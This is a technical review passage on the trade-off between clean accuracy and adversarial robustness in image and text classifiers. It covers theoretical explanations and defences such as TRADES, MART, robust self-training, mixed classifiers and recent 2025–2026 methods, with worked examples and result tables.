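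The extra examples are needed to reduce noise in the weights. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1, and the noise in each entry of an example has a standard deviation of 5. If a linear classifier uses one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights, each weight is 1 plus noise with that standard deviation. On clean inputs the noise mostly cancels in the sum, and accuracy is about 99.99%. But an attacker can shift each input entry by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the correct label's score. This lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which noise makes about four times larger. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, accuracy falls to about 47%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and raises accuracy under the same attack to about 99.97%.

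Prach and Lampert constructed a much harder case, in which each input has a set of large features, each $+1$ or $-1$, that determine the label by an arbitrary rule, and one tiny feature with the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature to classify every input correctly. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule, which requires training on nearly every combination of the large features. With 22 large features there are about 4.2 million combinations. A training set of 50,000 covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is below 51%.

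Neither result by itself explains why clean accuracy falls. In Schmidt and colleagues' problem, a classifier trained on enough data is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) address this gap in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They study linear regression without noise, where training on perturbed examples can increase the clean error even though the true rule is perfectly robust.

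A small example shows how training on correctly labelled perturbed inputs can increase error on clean ones. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, and the learner has seen only the input $(0,0,1)$, with the value 1. Of the many rules that fit, the learner chooses the one with the smallest weights, $(0,0,1)$, so its error on a new input is $x_1$. Training then adds a perturbed copy of the example, $(1,1,0)$, whose correct value is still 1. The smallest weights that fit both are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, and the error becomes $0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$. If $x_1$ typically has size 1 and $x_2$ has size 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to about 25. This happens because the learner has too little data to determine that $x_2$ is irrelevant. Robust self-training, which adds unlabelled inputs, removes the trade-off in problems of this kind.

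Experiments on images support the data explanation. Yang and colleagues found that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images, while an ordinary network reached 100% and 93.8%. Under PGD attack, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout raised its clean test accuracy to 85.2% and left its accuracy under attack almost unchanged. On SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%.

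More training images help more than dropout does. Prach and Lampert trained networks with a built-in guarantee against small $\ell_2$ changes on subsets of CIFAR-10, and each doubling of the training set added about five points of guaranteed robust accuracy. On RobustBench, one project's large network gained almost six points of clean accuracy from additional images from outside CIFAR-10. A shortage of data therefore seems to account for a large part of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It may not account for all of it, since even the current RobustBench leader, trained with 300 million synthetic images, is about a point less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

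### Too simple a classifier

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives examples in which the trade-off exists only among simple classifiers. In one of them, every feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum is right more than 99.99% of the time. The sum has a magnitude of about 800, but an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift it by 20,000, which is enough to reverse its sign. Every linear classifier is vulnerable in the same way, and using fewer features makes such a classifier harder to attack but less accurate. A classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes the attack completely and is as accurate as before.

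Rounding works so well because the clean features take only two values. Schmidt and colleagues studied a similar two-valued problem as a model of MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, and found that adding a thresholding step to a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST training images it needed. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned such thresholds by itself and lost only 0.4 points of clean accuracy. No equally simple step is available for photographs. Nakkiran also gives an example where a robust classifier needs exponentially more computation than an ordinary one, because it must compute a very hard function that an ordinary classifier can avoid by using one fragile feature.

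For real images, the best evidence for this explanation is that PGD training reduced clean accuracy less in the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues than in the narrow one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest how robustness might use up a network's capacity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. The overlaps cause little trouble on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. In small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, adversarial training reduced both the overlap and the number of features represented. Robust versions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet network, also showed signs of less overlap. A network that represents fewer features might well classify clean images less accurately, but Gorton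 and Lewis did not test this.

Capacity is probably not the main limit for today's larger networks. Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained network fitted nearly all its training images, even under attack, and Prach and Lampert fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with guaranteed robustness, but both groups' networks failed on new images. Prach and Lampert point out that a network that can fit 50,000 images robustly may still be too small for a much larger training set.

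### Labels that change within the budget

PGD training assumes that every image in the ball around a training image has the same correct label. If this is false, the network learns some wrong labels. Tsipras and colleagues note that perturbation budgets much larger than usual, such as 0.125 on CIFAR-10, can change an image's true class, which makes robustness at that size impossible.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that AutoAttack, even at 8/255, can make a CIFAR-10 image unrecognisable or turn it into something like another class. This is compatible with the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, because they looked for other photographs from the data set inside each ball, whereas an attack can create a new picture. Training on such images with their original labels could make a robust network misplace its boundary and misclassify some clean images too. Nobody in these studies measured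 the resulting loss of clean accuracy, but it should be largest for highly robust networks, because attacks on them change the visible content most.

### How far robust training moves the boundary

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* that robust training with a small budget $\epsilon$ moves the boundary between two classes only a little. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with a classifier that has the lowest possible error under attack. In any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' decision regions is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times $\epsilon$ if it is smooth.

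We can see the smooth case in one dimension. Near the point $x = 0$, suppose the density of class 0 is $a - 3x$ and that of class 1 is $a + x$. The densities are equal at 0, so the Bayes classifier puts its threshold there. Under attack, a class 0 point is lost if it lies above $t - \epsilon$, where $t$ is the threshold, and a class 1 point is lost if it lies below $t + \epsilon$. The best robust threshold therefore makes the two densities equal at those points:

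$$a - 3(t-\epsilon) = a + (t+\epsilon), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

The threshold moves towards class 1 because its density changes more slowly. With a budget of 0.1 it moves by 0.05.

The theorem measures distance, not the error rate. In the example, the extra clean error is $\int_0^t 4x\,dx = 2t^2$, which is only half a percentage point for $t = 0.05$. If many inputs lay close to the boundary, and one class clearly outnumbered the other there, a shift of the same size could cause many more errors.

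The result's conditions also make it hard to apply to photographs. It covers only two classes and allows classifiers of any complexity. It requires that the two densities vary continuously near the boundary and that inputs occur everywhere, leaving no gap between the classes, whereas Yang and colleagues describe the opposite. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, and multiplying this by a perturbation size of 8/255 gives about 96. Since no two images can be more than 1 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, the bound is uninformative unless the remaining factor is very small. A version for finite data needs at least about $\epsilon^{-3d/2}$ examples, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a number with roughly 6,900 digits.

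The result of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, so greater complexity does not avoid the trade-off. Morris and colleagues wrongly describe it as a result about linear classifiers, and present their own theorem as a complement to earlier trade-offs among simple classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the problem and bound the change as the budget shrinks, while Tsipras and colleagues consider a budget large enough to reverse the weak features.

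### Why adversarial training can raise accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on training sets of different sizes. With few examples, PGD training gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, and the advantage was more pronounced on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet. The advantage shrank as they added examples, and with the full training sets PGD training usually gave lower clean accuracy.

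Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce, because a small training set contains chance correlations that an ordinary classifier treats as real. Suppose an artificial problem has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, each with a true correlation of 0.03 with the label. With 200 training examples, chance typically shifts each measured correlation by about 0.07. A simple classifier that weights every feature by its measured correlation reaches about 90% clean accuracy with 200 examples and 99.9% with 10,000. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 would discard nearly all the weak features and keep the strong one, which gives 95% in both cases. This is five points better than the simple classifier with 200 examples, because most of what is discarded is noise, but about five points worse with 10,000, because the weak features then provide real information.

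This calculation holds for the artificial problem. It is only a likely explanation for real data, but it fits the text results well. Perturbing embeddings helped most on small labelled sets, both in Cohen and colleagues' work on bank customers' questions and with FreeLB and SMART.

Scarce labels cannot fully explain the gains in accuracy, since Miyato and colleagues also improved accuracy on IMDB and DBpedia, which have plenty of labelled texts. Small perturbation budgets probably matter more on those datasets. With the full MNIST training set, Tsipras and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise from 99.31% to 99.36% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, then fall to 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3. Larger perturbations also reduce accuracy on text. In Zhu and colleagues' SST-2 experiments, larger PGD steps made BERT more robust but less accurate.

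The aim of the training also affects the budget. Researchers who want a regulariser choose the budget based on clean accuracy rather than what an attacker might do, so their published results show more gains than losses. The 2016 text objective also keeps the full loss on clean documents, while PGD training drops it.

Adversarial training with small perturbations may reduce clean accuracy less on text than on images. The perturbation budget that Miyato and colleagues used for a whole IMDB review is much smaller than the distance between two unrelated words. Different reviews differ by at least one word, so perturbations within that budget rarely erase useful information. CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, contain useful signals that an attacker can erase with changes too small to see. A text network can also adjust its word embeddings, as when adversarial training moved "good" and "bad" apart,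 whereas an image network cannot change the pixels it receives.

Both of these last points are inferences from separate experiments, because none of the studies above compared images and text with matched budgets, amounts of labelled data and training objectives. The results on small image sets suggest that the kind of data matters less than those three factors. For instance, virtual adversarial training lowered the clean error on MNIST images too.

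## Methods that trade less accuracy for robustness

Training with a smaller perturbation budget raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. A better method would raise one without lowering the other, using the same network design and training images. Some methods do this, while others only trade one for the other. It can be hard to tell which a method does from published results, because they often compare networks of different sizes or with different training data.

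### TRADES

An attack leaves a classifier with a wrong answer in one of two cases. Either the classifier already misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but a change within the budget $\epsilon$ carries the image across the boundary between two labels. No image belongs to both cases, so the error rates add up:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{clean}} + R_{\text{boundary}},$$

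where $R_{\text{boundary}}$ is the share of images that are correctly classified but lie within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. Zhang and colleagues built their defence, TRADES, on this split.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the trade-off with inputs spread evenly along a line, where the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary, and its clean and robust errors are both 50%. Minimising the robust error would select this useless classifier. If we instead minimise $R_{\text{clean}} + \beta R_{\text{boundary}}$, where $R_{\text{boundary}}$ is the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within $\epsilon$ of a boundary,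 the striped classifier is preferred whenever $\beta$ is below 0.5.

Error rates jump when a label changes and are flat everywhere else, so gradient descent can't minimise them directly. TRADES replaces the clean error with the cross-entropy, and the boundary error with the largest change in the network's prediction:

$$-\log p(y\mid x;\theta) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid x;\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+\delta;\theta)\big].$$

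Zhang and colleagues prove that, for two labels, a closely related loss gives an upper bound on the robust error. Their extension to more than two labels is heuristic.

An example with two networks and an image with two possible labels shows what $\beta$ does. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack, so its cross-entropy is 0.11 and its KL divergence is 0.23. Network B gives the correct label probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, so its cross-entropy is 0.29 and its divergence is 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, the total losses are 0.13 for A and 0.29 for B, so training favours A. With $\beta = 6$, they are 1.46 and 0.43, so training favours B, which is less confident on the clean image but changes less under attack.

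The table shows the effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.4 gains about 4.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 2 to 5 gains only 0.7. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and increases robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%.

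The KL penalty in TRADES closely resembles the one in virtual adversarial training (VAT), but VAT is meant to improve clean accuracy, so it chooses its perturbation budget by accuracy on held-out data. TRADES takes its budget from the threat model. Both methods start from a small random displacement, but VAT usually takes one gradient step, while TRADES searches for the worst perturbation with ten projected steps of 0.007. TRADES also lets the clean prediction change during the weight update, whereas VAT holds it fixed. TRADES can therefore reduce its penalty by making the network less certain about clean images, which may contribute to its loss of clean accuracy.

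TRADES at first appeared to offer a much better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than ordinary PGD training, but much of its advantage came from when training stopped. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, TRADES with $\beta = 1$ gave 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Madry et al.'s network. With $\beta = 6$, TRADES gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Rice and colleagues later reached a similar robust accuracy using ordinary PGD training with early stopping.

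Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Robust Alignment*. They retrained several methods on the same wide network (WideResNet-28-10) and averaged three runs. Their CIFAR-10 results include MART, a later method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 100-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.49% | 54.37% | 50.96% |
| TRADES | 85.35% | 56.17% | 51.88% |
| MART | 82.78% | 57.47% | 50.89% |

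Here TRADES loses two points of clean accuracy and gains about one point under AutoAttack, so it exchanges accuracy for robustness without improving the tradeoff between them. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it raises clean accuracy from 47.79% to 51.14% with no loss under AutoAttack.

### Misclassified images and excessive margins

TRADES applies the same $\beta$ to every image. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes MART as applying the boundary penalty to misclassified images and adding it to the loss on attacked images. In practice, MART varies the penalty gradually by multiplying it, a KL term, by $1 - p(y\mid x;\theta)$. An image whose correct label has a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.8, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.1.

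In the table above, MART loses almost five points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with PGD training. It gains three points under PGD attack but none under AutoAttack, so it gives up accuracy without a reliable gain in robustness. It does better on CIFAR-100, where it loses three points of clean accuracy and gains 0.7 under AutoAttack.

In 2021, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued that adversarial training pushes the boundary needlessly far from some images. If the budget is 0.03 and the boundary lies 0.1 away, the extra 0.07 adds no robustness within the budget, but it may take space from another class. Their method, helper-based adversarial training, adds training images moved twice as far as the attack moves them, in the same direction. It labels each one with the wrong class that an ordinary network gives the attacked image, which pulls the boundary back toward the original image.

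*Robust Alignment* quotes 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% accuracy under AutoAttack for this method on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for PGD training. Different groups trained the two networks, so the comparison is rough, but this method also appears to trade some robustness for clean accuracy.

### Robust self-training

More training images should reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but labelling them takes human effort. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found that human labels for the extra images are mostly unnecessary. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps.

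1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network on both sets with an adversarial loss, for which they used TRADES.

The ordinary classifier is not robust, but it only has to label clean images, which it does well. Carmon and colleagues prove that the extra examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled in the problem Schmidt and colleagues studied, where the data form two round clouds of points.

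For CIFAR-10, they took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. They trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else, kept the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes, and removed any close to a test image. Training on these 500,000 images and the original 50,000 gave 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried. The published TRADES network, which was larger, reached 84.9% and 55.4%. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, so the extra images alone did not make the network robust.

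SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, which allowed a direct test of how much the labels matter. The attack budget was 4/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images raised both accuracies, and using their true labels added only 0.4 points to each. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with 8,000 labels and the 500,000 unlabelled images had higher robust accuracy than one trained on all 50,000 labels alone. Stronger data augmentation, which crops or recolours the labelled images, added essentially no robustness. A version of VAT adapted for defence scored 3 to 6 points lower than robust self-training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a concurrent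 project, reached comparable results with a similar method.

The gains shrink as the set of extra images grows, and depend on which images it contains. Carmon and colleagues got about half the benefit from the first 100,000 images. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, gained another 1.83 points of robust accuracy by going from 200,000 to 500,000, and concluded that extra images help only if they resemble CIFAR-10. Robust self-training improves the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it uses eleven times as many images. With the same amount of data, it does no better than the loss used in its third step.

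### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Instead of looking for one network that does both jobs, one can combine two. Let $g$ be an ordinary network and $h$ a robust one. A mixed classifier averages their probabilities,

$$p(y\mid x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_g(y\mid x) + \alpha\,p_h(y\mid x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Under attack, $g$ may give a wrong label a probability of 1, which adds $1-\alpha$ to that label's probability in the mixture. The mixture is still correct if $h$ gives the correct label a probability more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than that of every other label. With $\alpha = 0.75$, this threshold is one third. If $h$ gives the correct label 0.7 and the wrong one 0.2, the mixture gives them 0.525 and 0.40 and is correct. It would be wrong if $h$ gave them 0.5 and 0.3, because the mixture's probabilities would then be 0.375 and 0.475.

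On a clean image, the same threshold lets $g$ correct mistakes by $h$. Suppose $h$ gives a wrong label probability 0.4 and the correct label 0.3, while $g$ gives the correct label probability 1. The mixture then gives the correct label 0.475 and the wrong one 0.3. Mixing works well because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong about a clean image.

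In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) trained a third network to choose $\alpha$ for each image. This network, adapted from a detector of adversarial examples, gives $h$ more weight when an image looks attacked. On CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack, compared with about 75.2% and 42.7% for the robust network alone.

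Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, dropped the third network and changed how certain the other two are. MixedNUTS gives the ordinary network's chosen label a probability of 1. It rescales the robust network's logits to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies

$$z \;\mapsto\; s\,\mathrm{sign}(u)\,|u|^{p}, \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}(z + c),$$

where GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU function. Small logits end up near zero, and an exponent $p$ above 1 stretches clear leads much more than narrow ones. With $p = 3$, values of 2 and 1 become 8 and 1, while values of 1 and 0.9 become 1 and 0.73. A search over 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$ sets the transformation and $\alpha$. It takes under ten seconds on a laptop, once an attack on the robust network has supplied the examples.

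MixedNUTS reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Judging from the reported changes in error rate, the robust network alone had about 93.3% clean and 71.1% robust accuracy, so the mixture raised clean accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.4. On CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87, a better trade-off than adaptive smoothing achieved with the same two networks.

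These gains come partly from extra data, because the ordinary networks trained on more images. For a fairer test, the group mixed two TRADES networks of the same design, one trained with $\beta = 0$ and one with $\beta = 6$. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the mixtures had a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than single networks trained with values of $\beta$ in between. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the smaller ones, though its training schedule probably didn't suit its size. The results therefore suggest that mixing improves the trade-off at equal data, but not that it does so at equal network size. Every image must pass through both networks, which takes at least 24.79% more computation than running the robust network alone.

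Testing a mixed classifier's robustness also requires attacks designed for it. In MixedNUTS, the ordinary network's output stays constant until its chosen label changes, so it has no useful gradient. A standard gradient attack would therefore follow only the robust network's gradient and could miss perturbations that exploit both networks. Bai and colleagues modified AutoAttack to get around this problem. In adaptive smoothing, an attacker can also try to fool the network that chooses $\alpha$. The method's designers showed only that this network resists the kinds of attack used in its training, which is why they trained it on an adapted AutoAttack.

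Designers who write the attacks on their own defence may miss a stronger one, as the designers of several gradient-masking defences did. Mixed classifiers have a partial safeguard. If the robust network favours the correct class by more than the threshold everywhere in the ball around an image, no attack within the budget can fool the mixture, whatever its effect on the ordinary network. But proving this is as hard as proving robustness for any other network.

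### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently returned to single networks and changed how training treats images near the decision boundary. In August 2025, Wang and Liu compared a PGD-trained network's logits on clean and attacked images. The logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on those where it failed. They concluded that PGD training makes the network too insensitive to perturbations of hard images, so these images no longer help to place the boundary. However, images near the boundary may have smaller logits to begin with, so a smaller change is enough to flip the answer.

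RPAT adds a penalty that makes the logits change evenly between the clean image and the attacked one. It compares the change over the first half of the path between the two images with the change over the second. If the correct label's logit falls from 6 to 2, it should be 4 at the midpoint. RPAT would penalise a value of 5.5, because most of the fall would then come in the second half.

In a related experiment, *Robust Alignment* (April 2026) defined boundary images as those that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the budget. Shrinking the training perturbations on these images, even to zero, hardly changed the network's robustness, while shrinking them on the other images severely reduced it. The resulting method, RAAT, uses small perturbations for boundary images and adds a second term to the loss. For this term, it makes two randomly altered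 copies of each image, attacks both and blends the attacked copies. The term trains the network to make its prediction on the blend match the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies.

The label-softening method of Lee and colleagues scores each training image from 0 to 1 by how often the network misclassified the clean version during the first 90 epochs, and softens the label more for higher scores. If the correct label has a target probability of 0.6 for an image that scores 1, it has 0.8 for an image that scores 0.5 and 1 for an image that scores 0. The other labels share the remaining probability.

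The table compares each method with the training it modifies, using the same network design and images. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, except that Lee and colleagues used A³, a similar but faster attack. ReBAT, a 2023 method, averages weights and rebalances the attacker and the defender during training.

| Method added | To | Network and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
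| RPAT | PGD | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92 → 83.20% | 46.74 → 48.00% |
| RPAT | PGD | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56 → 58.22% | 25.02 → 24.88% |
| RPAT | MART | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 77.93 → 75.44% | 46.70 → 47.03% |
| RPAT | ReBAT | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.25 → 86.76% | 54.78 → 54.97% |
| RAAT | PGD | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49 → 87.54% | 50.96 → 51.76% |
| RAAT | ReBAT | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.09 → 82.76% | 50.72 → 51.65% |
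| Softened labels | PGD | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.19 → 87.13% | 51.80 → 54.03% |
| Softened labels | TRADES | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.78 → 63.32% | 28.05 → 29.68% |

In most rows, either clean or robust accuracy rises while the other holds steady or also rises, so these methods slightly improve the trade-off. The exception is RPAT with MART, which gains a third of a point of robust accuracy but loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Even the largest gains, of about two points, are small compared with the nearly nine points of robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues' large network gained from extra images.

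Some of the smaller gains may not hold up. With a ResNet-18, RAAT improved on consistency training, an older method, by 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points of robust accuracy, about as much as results varied between runs. For RPAT combined with ReBAT on the PreActResNet-18, *Robust Alignment* lists 82.27% clean and 50.75% robust accuracy, but Wang and Liu had earlier reported 82.63% and 51.00%. Against their figures, RAAT leads by only 0.13 points of clean accuracy and 0.65 points of robust accuracy.

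Label softening has the best evidence of the three, because Lee and colleagues also tested uniform softening with the same average strength. Uniform softening raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 51.80% to 51.99%, so the method's gain depends on which images have softer labels. But soft labels can weaken attacks that rely on cross-entropy. On SVHN, the method raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but under A³ only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Weight averaging combined with distillation, in which a network learns from another network's predictions, performs similarly to label softening. In a longer CIFAR-10 comparison, it reached 88.28% clean accuracy and 53.49% under A³, while label softening reached 86.17% and 53.98%.

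The sparse fine-tuning method of October 2026 trains only the roughly 5% of weights with the largest gradients. Wang, Ding and Wang found that leaving the other weights in their pretrained state usually doesn't preserve clean accuracy. Compared with PGD training of all the weights of ViT-B, a large pretrained transformer for images, the method lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.04% to 82.55% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.16% to 41.61%. On a smaller version of the network, clean accuracy fell from 83.09% to 78.13% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.53% to 38.47%. The method's advantage is lower peak memory, 5.6 gigabytes on ViT-B instead of 6.6. Training all of ViT-B's weights with TRADES instead of PGD slightly improved both clean accuracy, to 86.24%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, to 41.38%.
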